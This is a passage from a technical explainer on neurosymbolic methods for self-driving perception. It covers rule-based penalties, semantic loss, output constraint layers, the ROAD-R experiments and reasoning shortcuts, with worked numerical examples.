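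### The case against hand-written rules

Critics argue that hand-written rules are expensive and never cover everything, and that larger networks will learn the same things from data.

The effort needed to write the rules depends on what they cover. Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code arduous and note that researchers often start with a small part, such as motorway driving. Language models may reduce this effort by drafting the rules. Rules for persistence, by contrast, take a few lines and apply unchanged in every country.

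Even short programs are easy to get wrong. The rule that Suchan and colleagues print for predicting where a hidden object will reappear uses the object's horizontal speed for both coordinates. This is probably a misprint, because in their example the object moves 107 pixels sideways but only 24 down. Their 2019 and 2020 papers also rank the solver's goals in opposite orders, yet report identical results on the three test sets both use. The order may have made no difference, or one of the printed programs may not be the one they ran.

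The Uber crash supports the criticism that written knowledge is incomplete. The car's path predictor assigned typical goals to each class of object, but pedestrians had no goal away from crosswalks. Loesch and colleagues describe many classical rule-based systems as brittle when information is incomplete, noisy or contradictory. They add that allowing exceptions in the language solves part of this problem but makes modelling and computation harder.

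Training data is also incomplete, and its gaps are harder to find than missing rules. In Tempe, investigators could identify the design decision that dropped the woman's history, and engineers could change it without collecting new images, but this happened only after she had died. To find missing rules earlier, engineers need the same searches and road tests that expose gaps in training data.

Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that turning sensor data into symbols requires extra learned components, which are often slow and brittle, and whose outputs may not mean what the rules assume. Their monitor still uses written temporal rules, but replaces words such as "cyclist" with conditions on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image. In several robot manipulation tasks,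 its verdicts agreed closely with the true state. Street scenes are more varied than these tasks, and a condition on embeddings is harder for a person to inspect than a rule about cyclists.

On larger networks, the evaluation by Suchan and colleagues gives the critics some support. With the rules in place, tracking accuracy for KITTI's cars was 50.5% with one detector and 30.6% with another. Changing the detector changed accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while adding the rules to the better detector gained about 5. A network that processes several images at once could also learn from video that objects persist, without anyone writing that down.

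Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), who all work for Bosch, argue in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* that networks trained to go directly from images to actions offer few ways to state and later check what a robot must not do. In their example, a robot tightens a screw, and a table limits the torque to 0.6 newton metres for that thread and material. The engineers already know this number, so there is little reason for a network to learn it from damaged screws. Wickramarachchi et al. describe a design but give no measurements, and they concede that symbolic methods struggle with noisy sensors, uncertainty and complex situations.

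Commercial driving software still had trouble keeping track of hidden people and objects in 2026. After traffic hid a police officer, the Waymo car lost track of an instruction that still applied and moved off. Waymo hasn't said whether a rule or a network was at fault, so the case doesn't show which would have worked better. Suchan and colleagues used detectors from 2015 to 2018, so a direct comparison would have to add the persistence rule to a recent video network and count how often it still loses pedestrians behind vehicles.

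## What changes when logical rules are built into the network?

The rules in the street-video tracker and the runtime monitors check a network's reports after it has made them. Engineers can also build rules into the network. They can add a term to the training loss that penalizes breaking a rule, put a layer of logical reasoning between the network and the training labels, or add an output layer that corrects any answer that breaks a rule. Researchers call all of these neurosymbolic systems.

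Suppose a network gives a traffic light a probability of 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green. Both exceed the 0.5 threshold, so the software reports a light that is red and green at once. The effect of a rule against this depends on where engineers put it.

| Where the rule is | When it acts | What it guarantees for a new image |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Only during training | Nothing |
| Reasoning layer | During training, and in use if engineers keep it | The conclusion follows from the concepts the network reports |
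| Output layer | In use, and optionally during training | The output obeys the rule |

A concept is a symbol, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", that the network extracts and the rules refer to. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet call penalties soft constraints and output filters enforced constraints. They reserve "certified" for constraints backed by checks or proofs. None of these constraints guarantees that a light the network labels red is really red, and a program that answers "green" to every image still obeys the rule.

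### Turning a rule into a penalty

Training needs a number that falls gradually as the network improves, but a logical rule is only ever true or false. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive such a number from probability. They treat each output as the probability that a label is true, imagine drawing all the labels independently, and compute the chance that the result obeys the rule. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that chance:

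L = −ln Σ (Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pⱼ))

The sum covers every combination of labels that obeys the rule. In each combination, i stands for the true labels and j for the false ones.

Three of the traffic light's four combinations obey the rule. "Red only" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, "green only" 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and "neither" 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. These probabilities sum to 0.52, so the loss is −ln 0.52 = 0.654.

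Xu and colleagues list conditions that a loss of this kind should meet. For example, a stricter rule must never give a smaller loss, and a rule that fixes a single label must give the ordinary training loss for that label. They prove that, up to a constant factor, only this formula meets all the conditions.

Fuzzy logic is an alternative that needs less computation. It allows truth values between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. If the score is 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green, "not red" has the value 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and "not green" the value 0.4. The value of the rule "not red or not green" depends on the formula for "or", which is usually a + b − ab (product), min(a + b, 1) (Łukasiewicz) or max(a, b) (Gödel). The penalty is 1 minus the rule's truth value. The last two columns below show how fast each penalty falls as the score for red or green falls, which determines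 how strongly training pushes that score down.

| Method | Probability or truth value | Penalty | Push on red | Push on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 0.52 | 0.654 | 1.15 | 1.54 |
| Product | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The Gödel penalty lowers only the smaller score, while the Łukasiewicz penalty lowers both equally and stops once they add up to 1. The other two penalties keep lowering the scores until one reaches zero. If an image has a label, the ordinary loss also moves the scores towards that label. Without a label, every penalty except Łukasiewicz lowers the green score more strongly, even if the light is green, so the rule reinforces whichever answer the network already scored higher.

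The value of 0.52 assumes that red and green are independent, but the colours of a traffic light are not. Without that assumption, the probability that the rule holds could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the ends of this range are the Gödel and Łukasiewicz values.

Logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can also have different fuzzy values. Stating the rule twice, joined by "and", lowers the Łukasiewicz value from 0.6 to 0.2, but the semantic loss stays at 0.654 because it depends only on which combinations obey the rule. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they tried two fuzzy encodings of "exactly one class is true". One always gave 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither was useful for training.

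### Learning from a conclusion

With a reasoning layer, a network can learn concepts that nobody has labelled. Suppose engineers have recordings of a careful driver and know only whether the driver stopped. They write

```
stop(I) :- red_light(I).
stop(I) :- pedestrian_ahead(I).
```

where I is an image. In one image, the network gives a red light a probability of 0.3 and a pedestrian 0.41. If the two are independent, the program derives "stop" with probability

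1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.41) = 0.587

If the driver did stop, the loss is −ln 0.587 = 0.533. Raising either score reduces the loss, so training raises both, and the pedestrian score rises slightly more. That score improves even though nobody drew a box around the pedestrian. The red-light score also rises, perhaps wrongly. Other images may correct it, but if they don't, the result can be a reasoning shortcut.

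DeepProbLog, for example, builds on ProbLog, a version of the logic programming language Prolog in which facts have probabilities. In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies those probabilities. The system calculates how the probability of the conclusion changes with the probability of each fact, and passes these gradients back to the network (Rader and Russo, *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, 2025).

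NeurASP combines a neural network with an answer set program, so engineers can write rules with exceptions, such as "stop for a pedestrian unless she is leaving the road". The network's outputs become probabilities for facts in the program. The probability of an observation, such as "the driver stopped", is the total probability of the answer sets that contain it. Training passes the error back through this total to the probability of each fact, and then to the network.

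When a label has many possible explanations, the training signal can become useless. Rader and Russo warn of this for problems with hundreds of thousands of answer sets. Suppose the label records only that a pedestrian appeared somewhere in a minute of video, which contains 1,800 images. If the network gives each image a pedestrian score of 0.01 and the images count as independent, the probability of at least one pedestrian is 0.99999999, so the loss is almost zero and training barely changes the network.

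Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic instead of probabilities. A network computes the truth value of Pedestrian(x) from the numbers that describe box x, and "for every box" becomes a kind of average. For example, one rule might be that anyone who pushes an object is a pedestrian. If a box has the value 0.9 for pushing and 0.4 for pedestrian, the rule has the Łukasiewicz value min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.4) = 0.5. Training raises the truth of all the rules together by backpropagating the error through this arithmetic, as through any other layer. But an average can hide a violation. If the rule is fully true for 99 boxes and fully false for one, its plain average is still 0.99. If engineers train a network this way and then use it without the logic, the rules have served only as a penalty during training and don't guarantee that its outputs on new images will obey them.

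### The price of exact probabilities

Exact methods have to account for every combination of labels, and a box with 41 possible labels has 2⁴¹ combinations, or about 2.2 trillion. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that obey the rules is called weighted model counting. It is at least as hard as deciding whether any combination obeys the rules, which is the NP-complete problem that makes network verification hard.

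Compilation can move most of this work to before training. A program rewrites the rule so that the alternatives joined by "or" exclude each other and the parts joined by "and" share no labels. The traffic-light rule becomes "not red, or red and not green". Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication then gives the exact probability:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

Without the rewriting, "not red or not green" would give 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, because the sum counts "neither" twice. After the rewriting, computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the new formula, but for some rules that formula is enormous. Rules that relate several objects are especially demanding, since twenty boxes with 41 yes-or-no labels each have 2⁸²⁰ combinations.

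Approximate systems leave out part of the sum. Scallop, which uses a database language related to Prolog, keeps only the k most probable proofs. In the driver example with k = 1, it would keep the proof through the pedestrian and drop the one through the red light, so it would compute the probability of stopping as 0.41 instead of 0.587. The red-light score would also receive no training signal, so if the driver had stopped for a red light, training would raise only the pedestrian score.

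Takemura, Inoue and Nishino report in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that SLASH, another system based on answer sets, removes cases with negligible probability. Early in training, when the network's probabilities are still poor, SLASH could remove the correct case. Fuzzy logic avoids the sum, but its values are not probabilities.

### 243 rules for street scenes

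The main test on driving data is ROAD-R (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022). It has 22 dashcam videos of about eight minutes each, with boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box has a set of labels from a list of 41 covering object types, actions and locations.

The team wrote 243 rules about these labels, of which 214 make two labels mutually exclusive, such as red and green. Others link actions to objects, for example "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". One rule classifies anything that pushes an object as a pedestrian. If a network had recognised that the woman with the bicycle in Tempe was pushing something, this rule would have contradicted every class that Uber's software gave her. The team left out "pedestrians cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. They also dropped "nothing moves both towards and away from the car", although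 it is true, because wrong labels in the data violated it.

The rules allow 4,985,868 combinations of labels, about one in every 440,000 possible combinations. Six video networks that were among the best at the time learned the labels without the rules. At every threshold tested, more than 90% of their predictions broke at least one rule, and at a threshold of 0.9, 99% did.

Many of these violations probably come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. One rule requires every box to have an object label, and another requires everything except traffic lights to have a location. A box with no labels breaks exactly these two rules. Most of the violating predictions broke about two rules, and violations were more common at high thresholds, which remove labels. But all six networks sometimes labeled a light both red and green.

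Giunchiglia and colleagues then added fuzzy penalties during training, corrected the outputs afterwards, or did both. The table shows average precision for the network that was best without rules, and the range of changes across all six networks.

| Method | Average precision | Change across the six networks | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 30.78 | – | at least 92% |
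| Łukasiewicz penalty | 31.78 | −0.32 to +1.38 | no significant reduction |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 30.56 | −0.40 to −0.16 | none |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 30.78 | 0 to +0.18 | none |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | −0.23 to +1.38 | none |

The penalty produced nearly all the improvement in accuracy, while compliance came entirely from the correction. The reported gains may be slightly overstated, because the team tried several penalty weights and thresholds and reported the best result for each method.

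The penalty for breaking rules left the number of violations almost unchanged. This may be partly because the penalty is calculated from fuzzy values, while violations are counted from yes-or-no labels. If each of the ten object labels has a score of 0.1, "at least one object label" has the Łukasiewicz value 1, so there is no penalty. But no score passes a threshold of 0.5, so the reported box has no object label and breaks the rule.

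The corrections came from a solver that searches for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that makes a prediction satisfy all 243 rules. This problem is NP-complete as well, but with 41 labels the solver took about a millisecond at most. Giving every change the same penalty made accuracy worse for all six networks. In the traffic-light example, removing "red" and removing "green" each take one change, so counting changes alone can't determine which label to remove.

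The weighted version multiplies a label's score by the network's average precision for that label. This can also go wrong. If red scores 0.8 and green scores 0.6, but the average precision is 0.3 for red and 0.5 for green, the weighted scores are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for red and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for green. The solver then removes red, although red had the higher original score.

### Output layers that cannot break the rules

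An output layer can also be part of the network during training. For the traffic light, a simple one would leave the red score r as it is and replace the green score g with

min(g, 1 − r)

When the red score r is 0.8, a green score of 0.6 falls to 0.2. Green is at most 1 − r, so red and green can never both exceed 0.5. This proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds for every image, including noise, and for a network of any size. None of the verifiers in the annual competition can provide such a guarantee for a network with billions of parameters. But like local robustness, the property concerns only the network's outputs, not what is actually on the street.

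If engineers train the network with this layer in place, errors flow back through it. When the light is green but the layer returns 1 − r = 0.2 for green, the loss pushes down the red score r, because the high red score caused the low green score.

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package that builds such layers from a text file with one rule per line. The rules can be logical clauses or linear inequalities, and engineers can use the layer during training or add it to a finished network. On the ROAD-R driving dataset, *PiShield* reports an average precision of 28.8 without the layer and 30.3 when the network was trained with it, using the method from *CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues). This 1.5-point gain is about as large as the best one in the 2022 experiments, and with the layer every output obeys the rules.

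An output layer enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. PiShield's introductory example requires every traffic light to have exactly one of three colours. But in Britain and Germany, lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. A layer with this rule would have to remove one of the two, and if it removed red, the car would receive amber alone, which normally precedes red. A light that is switched off also breaks the rule, so the layer would have to output a colour that isn't lit or output no traffic light at all.

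The guarantee that outputs obey the rules may also depend on the threshold for accepting a label. In the ROAD-R experiments, a correction at a threshold of 0.5 lowered an excluded label's score only to 0.499. Software that later used a threshold of 0.4 would again label a light both red and green.

ROAD-R's rules would do little to help detect the woman behind the van. Each rule concerns one box in one image, so none can express that she is still there when her box disappears. When her shoulder and leg appear and the detector gives them a score of 0.41, the rule that every box needs an object label could help. If every other object label scored lower and was about as reliable, the solver would probably raise "pedestrian" to just above 0.5, and the car would brake two images earlier. But a detector considers tens of thousands of candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them empty, and this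 rule would give every one an object label. The system would first have to determine which boxes contain an object, and the detector's score left that uncertain for hers.

### Obedient answers and correct ones

Xu and colleagues tested the semantic loss on a task with a much stricter rule. A network had to mark the shortest route between two points on a small grid with some connections missing, and the rule was that its marks must form a path between those points. In a second task, a network had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi.

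| Task | Loss | Answers that obey the rule | Entirely correct answers | Correct share of obedient answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | Ordinary | 7.0% | 5.6% | 80% |
| Shortest route | With semantic loss | 69.9% | 28.5% | 41% |
| Sushi ranking | Ordinary | 2.7% | 1.0% | 37% |
| Sushi ranking | With semantic loss | 55.3% | 13.6% | 25% |

The semantic loss greatly increased the number of correct answers, but about 30% of the routes and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule, which confirms that a penalty does not guarantee compliance. As a side effect, the share of valid routes that were correct fell from four in five with the ordinary network to fewer than half after training with the rule. This share is in the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

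Building rules into a network affects runtime monitors, which treat a broken rule as a sign of error. The more a network learns to follow the rules, the less engineers can infer from its compliance about whether its output is correct. If an output layer enforces the rules, a monitor that checks the same rules afterwards will never raise an alarm. Engineers can keep the warning by having the monitor read the scores before the layer changes them. A traffic light that scores 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green is suspicious, even if the corrected output is just "red".

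### Can rules replace labels?

Supporters of neurosymbolic systems often claim that rules reduce the number of labels a network needs. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) write in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that adding knowledge can make training substantially more data-efficient than it is with purely neural networks. They cite, among other works, the DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks papers of 2021 and 2022.

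A typical task in this field is to learn handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. A network without rules has to learn the sums of 100 possible pairs of digits. With addition built in, it only has to learn to recognise ten digits. The rule helps this much because each sum leaves at most ten of the 100 pairs possible, and a sum of 0 determines both digits. ROAD-R's rules, by contrast, leave almost five million possibilities for each box. Rader and Russo find that neurosymbolic systems based on answer sets often beat purely neural ones. But they also find that most of the datasets contain simple inputs unlike real scenes, and that many of the systems run out of time on larger problems.

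Xu and colleagues tested the claim on images with few labels and many unlabelled examples. Their only rule was that each image belongs to exactly one class. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a standard penalty for uncertain predictions, with no logic, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from making the network's predictions on unlabelled images more confident. On small photographs of clothing with 100 labels, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 81.8% in a single run, about five points below a later method without the rule. When all the training images were labelled, the semantic loss made practically no difference on any of the three datasets.

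The best evidence from street scenes comes from Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024). They trained one network on different shares of ROAD-R's labels, with and without fuzzy penalties for all 243 rules. The usual way of computing these penalties would have needed more than 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. They reduced this to less than 25 because each rule involves only a few labels. The table gives average precision.

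| Share of labels | No rules | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

With 10% of the labels, the rules helped almost as much as doubling the number of labels would have. With half the labels and the Łukasiewicz penalty, the network did better than with all the labels and no rules. With all the labels, two of the three penalties made the network slightly worse.

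Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here, because the network without rules did better with 75% of the labels than with all of them, and the Łukasiewicz version did better with 50% than with 75%. The test set is also not public, so the team reported each network's best result during training, measured on the same data used to choose it. The gain of almost four points with 20% of the labels is harder to dismiss.

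Adding unlabelled images improved all three versions only when the network first trained on labels alone. The team used 10% of the images with labels and another 10% without, applying the rules to both. When the rules acted from the start, the Łukasiewicz version fell from 26.24 to 25.48. When the network trained on labels first, the product version reached 27.24, more than the network without rules achieved with 20% of the labels. A likely reason for the difference is that rules strengthen the network's existing predictions, which are close to random at the start of training.

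Larger savings depend on the baseline used for comparison. The *2022 Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop Poster* (2022) reports preliminary results for a method that assigns provisional labels to unlabelled ROAD-R images and uses logic to make those labels more robust. With 10% of the labels, the score rose from 15.12 to 21.98. But the later experiment, with the same type of network and the same share of labels, scored 24.49 without rules. The two set-ups may differ, but the earlier baseline was probably weak. Part of the gain may also come from the unlabelled images rather than the logic.

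The rules can still save a worthwhile amount of labour. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe writing 243 rules as negligible work compared with labelling 22 videos, and engineers can reuse the rules for new recordings.

All of these driving experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In their 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues still cite the gain of 3.95 points as evidence for rules in the loss, along with MOD-CL, a detector that gives each box several labels and uses a rule-based loss. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) instead uses ROAD-R to test whether small changes to an image make a network's outputs violate rules they had satisfied. Neither work shows whether rules still help a recent video network trained on far more data. The shrinking gains in the table suggest the benefit would be small for common situations. It could be larger for rare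 ones, such as someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, for which even a large dataset has few labels.

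## Do a network's symbols mean what the rules assume?

If a network learns the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian" only from whether a careful driver stopped, its "pedestrian" concept may stand for something else. A network has learned a reasoning shortcut when its decisions are right and obey the rules but its concepts mean the wrong things. The general problem of connecting symbols to what they are supposed to stand for, called symbol grounding, is much older.

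### Right decisions from wrong concepts

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified driving task with one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. Suppose the network reports a red light wherever there is a pedestrian. The car still stops whenever the driver in the training data did, so the training loss is as low as it would be with correct concepts. More images would not help, even if they covered every combination of lights and pedestrians and were all labelled correctly. This makes a shortcut different from an accidental correlation, such as the one between pedestrians and zebra crossings, which weakens once the images show enough pedestrians elsewhere.

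The confusion does no harm while the rule stays the same, and Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts are not a problem for anyone who needs only correct decisions. But suppose engineers put the network into an ambulance and add a sensible rule that lets it pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. If a woman is crossing and the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", the reasoner will apply the rule correctly and the ambulance will drive on.

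The rule that keeps a hidden pedestrian in memory would fail for the same reason. It applies only to pedestrians, so if the network reports the woman as a red light, the program has no pedestrian to keep in memory when the van hides her.

The detector in the running example is largely safe from shortcuts, because people labelled the pedestrians in its training images. The networks trained on ROAD-R also had labels for every concept. Shortcuts are mainly a risk for unlabelled concepts, where rules were supposed to replace the labels. Researchers have found shortcuts in many standard benchmarks, but it is hard to say how common they are in real applications.

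### Four conditions

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on its rules, its training data, the training objective and the flexibility of the network. Marconato and colleagues connect these in a formula. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let β(g) be the decision that the rules derive from it. A remapping α gives, for each true combination, the combination that the network reports. The number of shortcuts is

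|{α ∈ A : β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g ∈ G}| − 1

where A holds the remappings the network could learn, G holds the combinations that occur in the training data, and the bars count how many remappings qualify. The formula subtracts 1 for the intended remapping, which leaves every combination as it is.

For the driving task, G has four combinations. Only "neither" means go, so the network must report it correctly. The other three all mean stop, so the network can report each of them as any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts.

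Stricter rules reduce the number of ways a network can reach the right decision with the wrong symbols. Engineers could add a rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network that reports a red light when it sees a pedestrian would then break the rule whenever the light is green, because it would report both colours. But a flexible network could still satisfy the rule by not reporting the green light in those cases, since the decision is "stop" either way.

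Each new combination of symbols in the training data is another condition that a remapping has to meet. Suppose a network learns digits from two pairs of images, a 4 and a 5 labelled with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled with the sum 5. It could read the 2 as 4, the 3 as 1, the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6, and both sums would still be right. Two more pairs would prevent this. A pair of 5s labelled 10 fixes the meaning of 5 and therefore of 4, and a 5 and a 3 labelled 8 then fix the meaning of 3 and therefore of 2.

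A less flexible network can learn fewer remappings. If the label indicates only whether two binary digits differ, a network that processes both digits together can learn 15 shortcuts. If the network applies the same function to each digit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

Finally, engineers can change the training objective, for example by requiring a second network to reconstruct the image from the concepts. This penalises a network that merges two digits into one concept, but not one that swaps them. Street images are also much harder to reconstruct than images of digits.

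If there are no shortcuts, the concepts are identifiable, meaning that any network that has a probabilistic reasoning layer and predicts the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. The proof assumes unlimited data and images that fully determine their concepts. The second assumption fails when, for example, a van hides the woman in the image.

### Two sums and eight mappings

Takemura and colleagues study shortcuts as a puzzle about which names fit a network's outputs. Suppose a network has four outputs, A, B, C and D, which respond to images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network has to learn which number each output stands for, and the only rules are

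A + D = 3 and B + C = 3

The intended mapping is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2, D = 3. If each number may be used only once, A can take any of the four values, and this determines D. The two numbers left over also add up to 3, and B and C can share them in two ways. So there are 4 × 2 = 8 valid mappings, and seven of them are shortcuts:

| A | B | C | D | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
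| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |

Now suppose someone labels output B as 1. C must then be 2, and A and D can be 0 and 3 in either order, so two mappings remain. The paper's introduction gives four, which is the number if outputs may share a value, because A could then be any of the four numbers. The worked example in the extended version by Takemura and colleagues confirms that two one-to-one mappings remain.

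The sums fail the paper's discrimination test, which requires that exchanging two numbers in a valid mapping never produce another valid mapping. Here, exchanging 1 and 2 does. Any set of rules without shortcuts passes, because it has only one valid mapping, but a set with shortcuts can also pass. In the paper's example, three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2.

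A traffic light that changes from green to amber to red and back to green has the same structure. Suppose the rules state only this order. If the network swaps two colours, the reported colours appear in the wrong order. But if it reports green as amber, amber as red and red as green, the order is still right, even though the car receives "green" at every red light.

### Checking the rules before training

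Engineers can look for shortcuts before they train anything. For the two sums, a short answer set program is enough:

```
output(a;b;c;d).  value(0..3).
1 { means(N,V) : value(V) } 1 :- output(N).
1 { means(N,V) : output(N) } 1 :- value(V).
:- means(a,V), means(d,W), V+W != 3.
:- means(b,V), means(c,W), V+W != 3.
:- means(a,0), means(b,1), means(c,2), means(d,3).
```

The second and third lines generate every one-to-one mapping, the next two remove those that make a sum false, and the last removes the intended mapping. The solver returns the seven shortcuts. The procedure first checks that the intended mapping obeys the rules. If that check passed and the solver returned nothing, the rules would have no one-to-one shortcut.

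No known method can quickly check every set of rules for shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues show how to translate any logical formula into a set of rules with one shortcut for each way of making the formula true. Deciding whether rules are free of shortcuts is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula can never be true, which makes it coNP-complete. One shortcut, which is quick to check, is enough to prove that the rules are not free of them, but proving that they are requires ruling out every possible shortcut. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the ways of making a formula true.

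To repair a set of rules, the paper's procedure picks any shortcut, finds an output where the shortcut differs from the intended mapping, and adds a rule that fixes this output's meaning. It repeats this until no shortcuts remain. In the example, it fixes B as 1 and then A as 0. It does not look for the smallest repair. Choosing the fewest additions from a given list is NP-hard when each addition may fix several outputs at once.

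The team tested both procedures on eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark collection for reasoning shortcuts. Four tasks use handwritten digits, two use drawings or rendered objects, and two concern driving. The solver stopped after 10,000 mappings. The repair ran on the version that lets outputs share a meaning.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, shared meanings allowed | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Outputs fixed by the repair |
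|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

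Every check took about half a second or less. The repair succeeded only by fixing every output, all 21 on BDD-OIA and all eight on Kandinsky, so someone would have to supply the meaning of every concept, just as they would without the rules.

The driving results may be too pessimistic. According to the extended version, the team represented each driving task by eight handmade examples instead of the full training data, and more examples can only remove shortcuts. The program that produced the two failed repairs may also have differed from the published procedure. Each round of that procedure fixes an output that was still open, so it should finish after at most 21 rounds, and the team allowed 100.

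rsbench includes a tool of its own, countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts. It translates the task into a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count the solutions. An estimate is necessary because the number of possible remappings grows extremely fast, from 256 for two yes-or-no concepts to about 16.8 million for three.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, which means labelling the concepts in some of the images. Training on a few hundred images marked "pedestrian, no red light" would penalise a network for reporting a red light in them. But a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label examples of every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million. Engineers could use a large pretrained model to label the images, but such models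 sometimes mislabel even basic visual concepts.

Prototypes need fewer labels than full concept supervision. Engineers label a handful of typical examples of each concept, and the network assigns new images to the concept whose examples they most resemble. If the concepts form clearly separate groups, this removes as many shortcuts as full concept supervision. But a pedestrian partly hidden by a van, with only a shoulder and a leg visible, may not look much like the typical examples.

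Training on several tasks at once uses labels for the extra tasks in place of concept labels. Ambulance drivers pass red lights but stop for pedestrians, so recordings of their decisions would separate the two concepts. Somebody has to collect those recordings, and the second task has to be well chosen. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with the digit pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, each labelled with its sum. A second label for whether the first digit is larger still leaves a shortcut, in which the network reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. They write that using the product as the second label leaves only the intended reading, but exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product. Labels for the sum, the product and the comparison together would leave only the intended reading.

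Architectural separation, in which the network processes each object on its own, needs no concept labels. If the network applies the same function to every digit, and the rule gives a different result for each repeated digit (0 and 0, 1 and 1, and so on), then enough examples of the final label guarantee correct concepts. Addition meets this condition. But the number of examples the guarantee needs grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, where ε is the maximum share of misread digits and k is the number of digits behind each label. Halving ε takes about four times as many examples for sums of two digits and about a thousand times as many for sums of ten.

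In street images, separation first requires finding the objects, using boxes drawn by people or by a detector that probably learned from boxes people drew. Even with separation, the network can still label every pedestrian a red light and vice versa.

Researchers have tried at least four remedies on BDD-OIA, including concept supervision and prototypes. According to the summary by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four removed every shortcut.

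If shortcuts remain, the system can at least report which concepts are doubtful. A method called BEARS trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. One may label pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite, so averaging their outputs gives low confidence in both concepts. Their outputs for green lights match, so confidence there stays high. BEARS needs no concept labels, and five to ten networks are enough in practice, but it does not remove the shortcuts, and training takes several times as much computation.

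A single network that gives each concept an independent probability can't easily represent this uncertainty. Suppose it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" 0.5 each because it can't tell them apart. The probability of neither is then 0.25, so the program derives "stop" with probability 0.75, and the loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. If the network gave either concept a probability of 1, even the wrong one, the loss would be zero, so training favours unjustified certainty. BEARS avoids this because each of its networks can give a probability of 1 to a different concept and still derive "stop".

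Engineers can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts people should label first. In experiments, this took fewer labels than choosing by the uncertainty of a single ordinary network.

### When the rules are learned too

Some models learn the rules too. A concept bottleneck model, for example, predicts concepts and then computes its answer from them with a simple learned formula, so a person can read both steps. If it is trained without concept labels, it can learn wrong concepts and a wrong formula that together still give correct answers.

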